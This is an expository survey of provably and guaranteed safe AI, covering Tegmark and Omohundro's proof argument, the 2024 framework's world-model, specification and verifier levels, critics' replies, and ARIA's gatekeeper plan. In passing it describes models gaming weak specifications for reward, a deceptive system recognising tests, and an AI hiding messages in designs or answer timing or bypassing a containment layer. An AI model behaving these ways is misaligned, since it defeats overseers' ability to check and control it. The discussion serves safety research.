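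A short checker also helps with the older problem of sabotaged compilers. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a way to sabotage a compiler so that it inserted a secret entrance into Unix and copied the sabotage into later versions of itself. None of this appeared in the source code, so someone could prove the source code correct and still have an insecure system. Omohundro answered in 2013 that people can write a proof checker themselves for whatever hardware they trust, check the program directly, and then use it to build up trust in everything else.

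People have to understand more than the 300 lines, however. Metamath's checker checks whether a conclusion follows from a set of axioms, but it includes no description of processors or operating systems. Before anyone can prove something about a program, somebody has to describe formally how the machine runs it. For real software, that description is likely to be much longer than the checker.

### Is it the only path?

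The full title of the 2023 paper calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument for this starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his more famous incompleteness theorem. It says that if a statement is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, then the axioms are enough to prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro reason as follows:

1. Even the largest computer has only a finite number of states.
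2. So if a safety property of the computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way.
4. If the AI is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will exploit the flaw.

They conclude that people need technology for which a safety proof exists.

The second step is correct for a finite model with completely specified rules, and showing this does not require Gödel's theorem. Suppose a device stores a three-bit number, so it has eight states, 0 to 7. It starts at 0, adds 2 at every step, and returns to 0 after 6. The safety property is that it never reaches 5. The proof is a list of the states it can reach, which are 0, 2, 4 and 6. If the device could reach 5, the list would contain 5 and the steps leading to it. The same method works for any finite model, because the list must eventually stop growing.

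The model's finiteness matters because in ordinary arithmetic, which has infinitely many numbers, some true statements have no proof from the usual axioms. These statements fail in other structures that satisfy the same axioms, so the completeness theorem doesn't guarantee them a proof, and a missing proof doesn't mean there is a counterexample among the ordinary numbers.

Even in a finite model, the proof may be too long for anyone to write. If the same device stores 300 bits, it has

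`2^300 ≈ 2 × 10^90`

states and can reach half of them. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write out the list. In this case there is a much shorter proof, because the number starts even, adding 2 keeps it even, and 5 is odd. That is an invariant, like the four claims about the water tank, and it works for any number of bits. But nothing guarantees that every safe system has a short invariant, and most complexity theorists expect that some have no short proof of any kind. A laptop has billions of bits of memory.

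So a system is unsafe if a safety property it needs has no proof, but people usually know only that they haven't found a proof, and in that case the system may still be perfectly safe. Similarly, a flaw can exist without being of any use to an attacker. For example, an outsider could open a lock with a secret 256-bit key by guessing the key, so it is false that no outsider can ever open it. But each guess has a chance of roughly 1 in 10^77, so even a superintelligent attacker would have practically no chance of guessing the key.

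For a lock like this, people would want to prove that a break-in is extremely unlikely. Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs about probabilities among the unsolved problems. Many such proofs in cryptography also rest on unproved assumptions, such as Rabin's assumption that factoring is hard.

The theorem also applies only to the model of a system. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip's circuits. Each time a rare instruction runs, it adds a little charge to the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A model that describes the chip in ones and zeros doesn't include the capacitor, so a chip proven secure in the model could still be insecure in practice. They suggest protecting the manufacturing process and designing chips that are easier to inspect. Both would help, but neither follows from the completeness theorem.

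Tegmark and Omohundro concede that a system could be safe even if no one has written down the proof, but they object that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate or fake. This is a good reason to want proofs when the adversary may be smarter than its overseers, and a better argument than the one from Gödel. It supports their claim that proof is the only way to *guarantee* safe AGI. They also call proof probably the only way to avoid existential risk, which would be true only if unproven systems were very likely to fail. Muehlhauser had similarly overstated the case in 2013 when he warned that an AI without a proof definitely would not work.

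### The forecast and what happened

In 2023 AI could not yet write the proofs this plan needed, but Tegmark and Omohundro expected it to do so soon. According to their paper, an OpenAI system had proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020, and a Meta system had proved 82.6% in 2022. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs, a task they call vericoding. Together, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded. The best single model for each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code. Tegmark (2025) presented the combined figures that November in a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*.

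Progress in 2026 was much faster. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks, and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, put the proofs at 180 million lines. The people who verified seL4 had needed about 20 person-years to write 200,000 lines. Tegmark and Omohundro were right that AI would soon write proofs far faster than people.

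Claude's proofs about these libraries guarantee less than the seL4 proof does. Claude started from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a library many automatically generated inputs to see whether any causes a crash, and turned each test into a claim about every input up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, and they rest on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They show that a test program finishes without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own built-in checks. A library that returned wrong answers could still pass unless the test checked the answers, just as a packet filter that discarded every packet would have satisfied Necula and Lee's rule.

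As AI gets better at finding proofs, mistakes in the specifications matter more. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised, Tan (2026) trained open-source models on such tasks, rewarding them whenever Dafny accepted their programs. Their share of the available reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because they exploited weak specifications without solving the intended problem. After Tan removed the flawed tasks and let the models try again in response to error messages, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

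The proof checker worked correctly in Tan's first experiment. The models proved what the specifications required, but the specifications required too little. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's decision to keep people in charge of specifications, but it also shows how hard that job will be. People who wrote programs had at least some idea of what a vague specification was meant to achieve, while a system trained only to satisfy the checker is not rewarded for achieving it.

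### Getting code out of a large network

None of these results shows that anyone can turn a large neural network into verified code. Claude wrote proofs about existing software, after patching some of it. In the vericoding tests, models wrote short programs to match a specification. Neither project extracted what a network had learned in a form people could verify.

The evidence for extraction comes from much smaller networks. In his 2023 talk, Tegmark described an experiment with Ziming Liu. They trained a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step and keeps some memory between steps, to add binary numbers. They then used an automatic procedure to extract a Python program for the same task from the network. They put the algorithm into Dafny and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data.

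Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried the approach on 62 simple algorithmic tasks. Their method, MIPS, treats the network's memory as a set of separate states, works out how each input moves the network from one state to another, and looks for a short formula that describes these moves. Addition needs only two states, because the network only has to store whether to carry a 1. MIPS produced working code for 32 of the tasks. GPT-4, which wrote code directly, solved 30 but failed on 13 that MIPS solved.

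A large language model is a much harder case. Anyone could write out its arithmetic as ordinary code, but extraction is useful only if it produces parts whose purpose people can state and use in a proof. A network that adds numbers has learned a compact method that could be extracted, but one that translates novels may have learned millions of small regularities about words, and a program containing all of them might be as hard to verify as the network itself.

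Tegmark suggested in 2023 that most of a large model's parameters store facts, and that engineers could separate these from a much smaller set of algorithms and prove things only about the algorithms. This would leave less to prove if the two can be separated. But a system's behavior also depends on its facts, and some facts, such as how to make a virus more contagious, are dangerous in themselves.

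Many of the most valuable skills also lack a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that machine-learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to program. Nobody has a formal definition of a good translation. A proof could show that a translation program never connects to the internet, but not that it translates correctly. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark preferred the example of a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, where engineers can specify much more precisely what they want.

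He also conjectured that extraction will get easier as AI improves. Cats can't write down anything they know, people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into code, and a superintelligent network might be able to export a great deal of its knowledge. He gave no experimental evidence for this. If he is right, extraction will work best on the most capable networks, which are also the most dangerous to run.

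## The guaranteed safe AI framework, 2024

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Davidad, Tegmark, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, realised there how similar their research plans were. In May 2024 they and 13 other researchers published a joint framework, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper used the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give a quantitative guarantee.

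The plans differ considerably. Tegmark and Omohundro, unlike davidad, wanted to replace neural networks with verified code. Bengio wanted AI to learn many possible theories of the world from data and weigh them by how well they fit. Russell proposed a kind of game in which an AI and a person share a goal that only the person knows, so the AI has to ask and listen. Sanjit Seshia worked on verifying machines with learned parts, such as self-driving cars, and Christian Szegedy on teaching AI to do formal mathematics. According to the group, the General Problem Solver, a program from 1961, was arguably the first to have the three-part design.

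They all doubted that testing alone could show a powerful AI to be safe. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Good test results support a prediction only if the system will meet similar conditions in use, and a deceptive system might recognise a test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare relying on tests with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a better theory, failures fell below 0.4% per decade.

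### The definition

By their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that meets three criteria:

- The specification encodes how much risk society will accept, which people should ideally decide together.
- The verifier guarantees that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. It may supply a proof certificate (data that lets a simple program confirm the claim), a bound on a probability, an estimate that becomes correct with unlimited computing time, or something comparable.
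- The world model covers every future effect of the AI and its surroundings that matters to the specification, and errs on the side of caution where feasible.

An appendix puts this in symbols. A policy π chooses actions on the basis of what the system has observed and done so far. A world model *m* gives, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what happens next, as in davidad's earlier plan. A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a score between 0 and 1, and a verifier V calculates or estimates that score. The system qualifies if

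`V(π, m) lies in the permissible set`

For the water tank, π is the rule for switching the pump, *m* consists of the two rates and the delay, and ψ could be the probability that the level stays between 1 and 12 inches for a year. People might permit any score above 0.999.

The definition sets no requirements for how the policy works inside, and Dalrymple and colleagues write that a system can qualify even if nobody can interpret it. The definition is so broad that it includes estimates that would become correct only after unlimited computing time, which many people would hesitate to call a guarantee. To separate stronger versions from weaker ones, Dalrymple and colleagues rate each of the three parts on a scale of how much safety it would give if it worked.

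### World models, levels 0 to 5

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can see inside |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by asking whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models, possibly AI-drafted, that human experts have fully audited |
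| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the guarantee holds in every possible world |

A causal model describes which things affect which others, and how strongly. Level 3 is the closest to davidad's plan. A level 1 simulator might predict just as well, but nobody could tell in advance where it would go wrong. Yu (2026) concludes in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe to rely on. Errors can also come from the sensors, the system's memory, its planning or later updates.

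Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model, but only level 5 can do without one, because its guarantees hold whatever the world is like. A proof that a sorting method always puts numbers in order is at level 5, but few useful safety claims are like that. A single system can mix levels, with a very rigorous model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would amount to an AGI. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check every case. Suppose a pedestrian stands 10 metres from a car's path and can run at no more than 5 metres per second. They cannot reach the path in less than two seconds, whatever they are thinking,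 so a car that can always stop within two seconds is safe. This approach makes the car cautious, because it has to brake even for people who have no intention of crossing.

### Specifications, levels 0 to 7

The scale for specifications runs from no specification to a complete account of everything people might want in every situation. At level 1 a panel of people judges the system by intuition, and at level 2 an AI that nobody can interpret applies rules written in ordinary language. Formal rules begin at level 3, where people specify limited properties that are fairly easy to express, such as a ban on making certain pathogens.

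Level 4 covers concepts that are hard to define. The rule is written in logic, for example "the robot never strikes a person", but a neural network decides what counts as a person. A proof can then be correct even if the network mistakes someone in a costume for furniture. At level 5, AI assembles the specification from parts, all of which people have audited. At level 6, people write comprehensive safety rules by hand, with great effort. Level 7 would require specifying more than even MIRI had hoped to.

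Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. A tank controller that keeps the water within its limits has met its specification and has nothing more to gain. A system that has to make as much diamond as possible can always do better, so it always has a reason to look for loopholes or more resources.

The group offers a starting point for defining harm, based on work by Joseph Halpern and others. The definition needs a scale of how good each outcome is, from 0 to 1, and a default value for what is normal in the circumstances. An action causes harm if its outcome is below the default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose the default for a patient is 0.8 and the doctor's treatment leads to 0.5. The doctor has harmed the patient if another treatment would have led to 0.7, but not if no treatment would have beaten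 0.5. If the default were 0.4, there would be no harm even if the better treatment was available.

Someone must choose the default and score the outcomes before the definition can work, and most disagreements about harm are about those two steps. Dalrymple and colleagues say that applying the definition in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### Verifiers, levels 0 to 10

| Level | What the verifier does |
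|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 to 3 | Runs tests, from improvised ones to standard sets and randomised templates |
| 4 and 5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures, at level 5 by also using the system's internal states |
| 6 and 7 | Uses a method that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much it has covered so far |
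| 9 | Gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which a formal proof can bring down to zero |
| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read, understand and check |

Strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. A verifier's upper bound is sound if the true probability of failure in the world model never exceeds it. A bound of 1% is sound when the true probability is 0.2%, although it is not very precise.

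Levels 9 and 10 differ in whether people can follow the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues write in a footnote that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because "humans need not understand the system or proof", only the proof checker.

The 2024 framework is the clearest written break with MIRI's plan. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein held that people should trust a particular system only if they understood precisely why it should solve its problem. Tegmark and Omohundro dropped that condition in 2023. A year later 17 researchers, including some of the best known in AI, treated a readable proof as an optional extra at the top of a scale, though they still wanted people to understand the world model and the specification.

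Some protection is lost at level 9. People who read a proof sometimes notice that the claim is true for a trivial reason. Someone reading a proof about a sorting program, for example, would see at once if the program always returned an empty list. A checker would accept the proof, so reviewers have to find that mistake by studying the specification alone.

### What the AI would do

Dalrymple and colleagues propose using AI in all three parts of the framework. For the world model, they suggest that language models write probabilistic programs. These programs make random choices, so running one many times shows how likely each outcome is. A program for an epidemic might give each contact between two people a certain chance of passing on the infection. People can read such a program, especially if the AI learned from code that people wrote. The main difficulty is getting the program to predict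 well.

AI could also learn models directly from data. Many learning methods settle on one explanation and are then confidently wrong in new situations. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but only one predicts that a new chemical process will explode. A method that keeps a single theory has an even chance of discarding the one that predicts the explosion. Bengio's approach is to train a network to sample theories in proportion to their probability, so that both remain and the verifier can account for the possible explosion. Those probabilities are usually impractical to calculate exactly, so the approach relies on approximations that improve with more computing power.

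AI could help write specifications by suggesting rules, criticising them, and finding cases where two versions differ. For sorting, one such case is the empty list. People would then see which version they meant.

The proofs are the job with the most detailed plan. It comes from Szegedy's work in 2020, which Dalrymple and colleagues outline. One AI, the translator, turns ordinary mathematical writing into formal statements. Another, the prover, tries to prove them. Each produces training material for the other:

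1. A language model indexes all the existing literature in mathematics and computer science, so that both AIs can look things up.
2. The translator starts with the small number of translations that people have checked. It also practises by translating statements into formal language and back, and comparing the result with the original.
3. The prover starts with the existing library of formal theorems. It then attempts the translator's statements, sometimes with the original written proof as a guide.
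4. A proof checker tests each attempt. If a statement has a valid proof, and is as useful for proving other things as the original was, it counts as a correct translation and the translator trains on it. The prover trains on the successful proof.
5. The better translator supplies more statements, the better prover confirms more of them, and the cycle repeats.

Step 4 tests usefulness because a bad translation may be easy to prove. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translator leaves out the word "primes", the prover will succeed immediately, but the result won't help with anything that depends on the conjecture. Without this test, the loop would reward the translator for making statements trivial. Tan's models later learned to exploit weak specifications in a similar way.

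Dalrymple and colleagues thought that developers could build such a prover without much danger, and that it would not need human-level general ability. It would interact only with a proof checker and could only add facts to a library. Since it would study only mathematics and computer science, it would know little about the outside world and have little scope for seeking power there. Ngo and Yudkowsky had argued about this sort of AI in 2021, when Yudkowsky doubted that the ability to prove theorems would stay separate from other abilities. The computer science literature also covers processors, networks and security flaws, the parts of the outside world that an AI would need to understand first in order to escape.

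Developers have mostly not kept theorem provers separate from general-purpose models. Claude, which wrote the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, is a general-purpose model that also knows about people, money and politics. The checker protects users from Claude's false proofs just as well as it would from a specialized prover's, but the argument that the prover is harmless because it knows only mathematics no longer applies.

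### How errors in the model add up

A footnote in the 2024 paper gives a simple formula for what a proof is worth when the world model may be wrong. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification in the model for *n* steps. The chance that the model is right at the first step is at least 1 − *e*. The chance that it is still right after two steps is at least (1 − *e*) × (1 − *e*), and so on. So the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

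`(1 − e)^n`

| Chance of error per step | Safe for 1,000 steps | Safe for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | at least 99% | at least 90% |
| 0.0001 | at least 90% | at least 37% |
| 0.001 | at least 37% | at least 0.005% (almost no guarantee) |

These are lower limits, because many errors in a model do no harm. But the guarantee weakens quickly. A system that acts once a second takes a million steps in less than 12 days. To be 99.9% sure it would stay safe for that long, people would need a model with an error rate of about one in a billion per step.

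Yudkowsky had used the same arithmetic to argue for proofs. He worried about a small chance of corrupting an AI's goals each time it rewrote itself, and a formal proof could remove that chance. But a better proof doesn't change *e*, because *e* measures how well the model fits the world.

The formula is also valid only if the error rate *e* holds for whatever the policy does. Engineers might measure a rate of one in 100,000 on ordinary data, but it could be far higher for a policy that a planner picked out of millions. Davidad's plan faced the same adversarial pressure.

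Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor, like Mitsch and Platzer's, that hands control to a simple backup system when the model turns out to be wrong. They also suggest that operators approve a policy for a short period and require a new proof before it continues, which keeps *n* small. They argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous AI needs to be right only about its own plan, while a safety model has to be right about everything that could go wrong, in a form that people can audit.

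### The critics on the physical world

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, published by Andrew Dickson in August 2024, is the most thorough criticism of the framework and of Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier paper. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has ever had one for a machine in the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal methods to rule out certain bugs in the landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

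Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, answered him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but says that a model can be right without being exact. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it is right whether the real temperature is 20 or 45. Her example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained in a simulation and could beat most human players. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was hard to simulate, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs.

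As Ammann concedes, nobody had proved how inaccurate the spring model might be, so the robot is evidence that such models can be useful, but not that they are sound. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which the error of learned world models can be measured, which is closer to what her argument needs.

Dickson also thought the framework's supporters were promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach "does not rely on guaranteeing a 0% failure rate", since a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This reply seems right about the 2024 paper, though the word "guaranteed" in the framework's name makes the misunderstanding easy.

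Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's LessWrong post that physics is in much better shape than Dickson suggests. He argued that known laws cover everything in ordinary human experience and that engineers have reliable models built on top of them. Another commenter objected that those models are local and rely on measurements at every level. The commenter argued that someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not work out how it freezes under pressure. The two points are compatible, because engineers do have good models of transistors and bridges but got them by experiment, one kind of system at a time. This makes guarantees more plausible for familiar machines than for anything new an AI might invent.

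### Missing data and the dangerous virus

A model also needs data about the initial state of what it simulates. Dickson considers what it would take to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was about the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, all more complicated. Google scientists later mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

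The 2024 paper discusses this problem in a footnote. Even perfect knowledge of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on what human cells contain. Dalrymple and colleagues say that people must infer such facts from observations and allow for uncertainty, but Dickson complains that they do not develop the point.

Ammann replies that showing a virus can't infect people doesn't require simulating a body. It would be enough to model whether each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. Each calculation covers a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, so she would add a second stage that looks for antibodies against anything risky.

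This is a good example of replacing an impossible question with an easier one, but the easier question covers only entry into human cells. Dickson had mentioned that someone might use gene-editing tools to insert harmful DNA directly into a cell. A sequence could also code for a poison. Ammann herself calls the full scheme too hard for current capabilities.

Omohundro proposed a much simpler version in a comment under the post. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. Engineers could plausibly build that, because the proof would concern only the machine and its list. People would still have to decide which sequences are safe. The 2024 paper is more ambitious and describes a "bioengineering agent" that verifies the risk of each sequence against a model of how molecules cause disease.

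### Human behaviour and harm

Dickson thinks chatbots are an even harder case than viruses. A reply might end up in a political speech or in an email to a stranger, so nobody knows whose mind to model. It is also unclear what to forbid, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

Ammann largely agrees with him on this. She does not think the approach suits chatbots, or anything else that depends on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She also limits it to AI that is too weak to discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. This limit excludes, by assumption, the AI in Yudkowsky's air conditioner example, whose plans rely on physics its operators have never learned.

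The AI Ammann has in mind may still be able to manipulate people, and it could hide a message in the details of a design. She would therefore demand a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, so it communicates at most one bit of information. If 1,024 designs were equally acceptable, its choice among them could carry 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024. But few engineering problems have a single solution. People could ask for the shortest acceptable design, but proving that no shorter one exists is often much harder than proving that a design works. Ammann would also accept a looser limit on the number of bits. A commenter pointed out that the AI could leak more information through how long it takes to answer.

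Harm to other computer systems is also difficult to specify. A supporter of proof-carrying code, commenting on LessWrong, believed that a program could carry a proof of its own good behaviour. But a sequence of ordinary requests could trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. To prove that a program never does this, someone would have to model that server and every other system the program might reach.

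Ammann's answer is that people can mark out which states of a particular system are acceptable, without defining harm in general, and check only that a simple backup controller can always keep the system within them. In the water tank, the level rises by 1 inch per second and the backup needs two seconds to stop the pump, so it must take over at 10 inches or below to keep the level from passing 12. A clever AI that nobody understands can run the pump in any way until the level reaches 9. Two more seconds of pumping would then bring the water to 11, too high for the backup to keep it within the limit, so the backup takes over after one second. The check only has to cover the next two steps, however long the tank runs.

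This is a neat solution for a tank or a power station, and it also reduces the problem of long time horizons. But it depends on a working backup controller and a safe state to return to, and no such controller exists for a virus after its release or for a lie that a million people have read.

### Cost, timing and trust

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular tool for testing software, argued more impatiently against the framework in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification, but he thinks a world model doesn't solve the original problem and has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time studying the threats directly. He also calls the numbers inside large networks "completely intractable" for proofs. Ammann agrees, but says this isn't an objection to her approach, which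 checks what a system proposes to do and not the network behind it.

He also doubts that verified software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it can't, companies will go on using systems without guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues hope their approach will become cheaper than testing over time, because a developer has to pay for a full set of tests with every new AI but could reuse a specification and a verification method. Reuse saves money where the setting stays the same, as in an electricity grid, but a new use needs a new world model, which is the expensive part to build.

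Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with the hardest parts, modelling and specification. Experts have spent millions of hours on those problems, and he saw no reason why AI at the level of human experts would suddenly solve them. He thought that by the time superhuman AI could, it would be too late. Ammann expected help much sooner, from AI assistants that draft formal models and look for gaps in them. She wanted people to stay in charge of the modelling, since an AI that did all of it could introduce mistakes or deliberate flaws.

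Events have since supported both of them on proofs, which AI now writes in enormous quantities. There is less evidence on modelling, and most of it concerns software. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) had AI agents write the specification, the model and the proof for PocketFlow, a small program that lets a language model take actions on a computer. They restricted the information the agents could use, to prevent them from writing a specification that was true by construction. PocketFlow is far simpler than a hospital or an economy, but modelling it is the kind of work that Dickson thought would stay with people for longer.

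He also raised a problem of trust between rivals. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that countries could check each other's certificates, much as nuclear powers verify treaties. But a certificate describes a design, so an inspector also needs to know that the actual machine was built to that design and has no hidden back door. Ammann would link the machine to its certificate with cryptography and tamper-proof hardware like Tegmark and Omohundro's. That would reduce the inspection needed, but somebody would still have to inspect the factory.

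Under Ammann's post, a commenter who appears to be Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He complained that its supporters discuss simple, closed systems when arguing that it is feasible, but powerful general AI when arguing that it is important. Another commenter thought it was unfair to expect working projects less than a year after the paper. That reply is fair about the timing but doesn't address the complaint about scope, which Ammann's list of suitable uses tends to confirm. Her best answer is that secure software and infrastructure would make it harder for a dangerous AI to do damage, even if nobody can prove anything about the AI itself.

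### Impossibility results and narrower guarantees

Several recent papers instead prove that some guarantees are impossible. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper that has to decide from a program's code whether it may run. The program must obey three rules: it must never perform a forbidden action, never let its output depend on a secret, and always answer eventually. Pérez-Acle proves that, for each rule, no system of checkable certificates can cover every program that obeys it and no others. Suppose the forbidden action is opening a safe, and someone submits a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly if the conjecture is true, so a certificate for it would settle a famous open problem.

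The general argument uses the same method. For any computation, there is a program that runs it and opens the safe if it finishes. This program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes. If the gatekeeper had a certificate for every safe program, anyone could find out whether a computation finishes by running it and searching for a certificate at the same time. Eventually, either the computation would finish or the search would find a certificate. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all computations, so some safe programs have no certificate. A time limit removes the obstacle in principle, but for some programs the check then takes about as long as running the program to the limit.

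*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a related result by measuring how much information a case contains. Any fixed verifier will fail to certify some very complex cases that do obey the rules, however much computing power it has. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) find that if "safe" means never making a false claim, an AI cannot be safe, trusted and as capable as people at everything at the same time.

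These results barely weaken the 2024 framework. A gatekeeper may reject safe programs, and nobody needs the program about Goldbach's conjecture. Omohundro had made this point to Dickson's readers when he said that people need to verify only the programs they design for the purpose, not every possible program. Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, if such a list exists. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the troublesome cases were deliberately constructed rather than typical, but an AI trying to waste its overseers' time could construct them.

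A more practical response is to prove a narrower claim. Moon and Varshney's proof treats the AI as a black box that might request any action, and shows that PocketFlow will carry out only the permitted ones. This requires no model of the AI's goals, of biology or of human psychology. The guarantee covers actions such as sending data to a forbidden address or deleting files. It does not cover lying, because a permitted message can contain a lie. The proof also assumes that the AI can affect the world only through PocketFlow, so a flaw in the underlying operating system could let the AI bypass it.

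### The Singapore Consensus

By 2025 the approach had a recognised but modest place in AI safety research. That April more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for the field. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025) includes a short section on "guaranteed safety by design". It lists three lines of work: turning what a network has learned into verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling large systems from small verified parts. It adds that a guarantee might cover only some parts of a system, which would leave people with less to supervise.

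Bengio, Russell and Tegmark sat on the committee that planned the document, so its inclusion of their approach is not an independent endorsement. But the other participants, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, commented on the drafts. The section on the approach is one of many, with others covering testing, interpretability and monitoring. According to the document, nobody could use these techniques with the models and methods of 2025 to give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems would behave.

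A year later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its agenda for the field. It gave the same reason for optimism as Ammann, that AI coding agents could make such proofs practical on a large scale, and applied it to the software and infrastructure around AI systems.

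## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds research it thinks would not happen otherwise, made davidad a programme director. In February 2024, he published the thesis of his programme, Safeguarded AI, which had a budget of £59 million over four years. In ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), he compares the safety assurances he wanted for AI with those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

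The immediate goal was much smaller than ending the "acute risk period". davidad wanted the programme to end with a convincing demonstration, in at least one narrow field, of an AI system that outperformed existing methods and came with a quantitative guarantee. One candidate was the electricity grid. Britain spent £7 billion on balancing its grid in 2022/3, so an AI that cut the cost by 1% would save £70 million a year. But grid operators can't give control to a system that might cause a blackout.

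### How the gatekeeper would work

The plan depended on a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that lets an autonomous system operate only with a checked safety proof. Davidad's original thesis describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Developers take several copies of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models available, and train each copy for a different job. One discusses risks and benefits with groups of people and turns their answers into a draft safety specification. Others draft parts of the world model, using conversations with scientists, published papers or data.
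2. People audit every proposed change to the model or the specification. A shared database keeps track of the versions.
3. Another copy of the frontier model learns to do the actual task, such as running a grid. Its training also aims to make it easy to verify.
4. An AI searches for a proof certificate showing that this system meets the specification in the world model.
5. A proof checker, which is itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate. If it rejects one, it returns an error message or a counterexample, and the training continues.
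6. The operators deploy the system only if the checker has accepted its certificate.

Most of this comes from the open agency architecture, with frontier models now filling nearly all the roles. Davidad also limited the AIs that draft the world model and the specification to roughly human level, while those that search for proofs or do the task could be far above it. The lower limit makes sense because people, not the checker, have to catch a bad world model. A human-level AI could still mislead a tired reviewer, but it would be less likely to hide a flaw that no reviewer could find.

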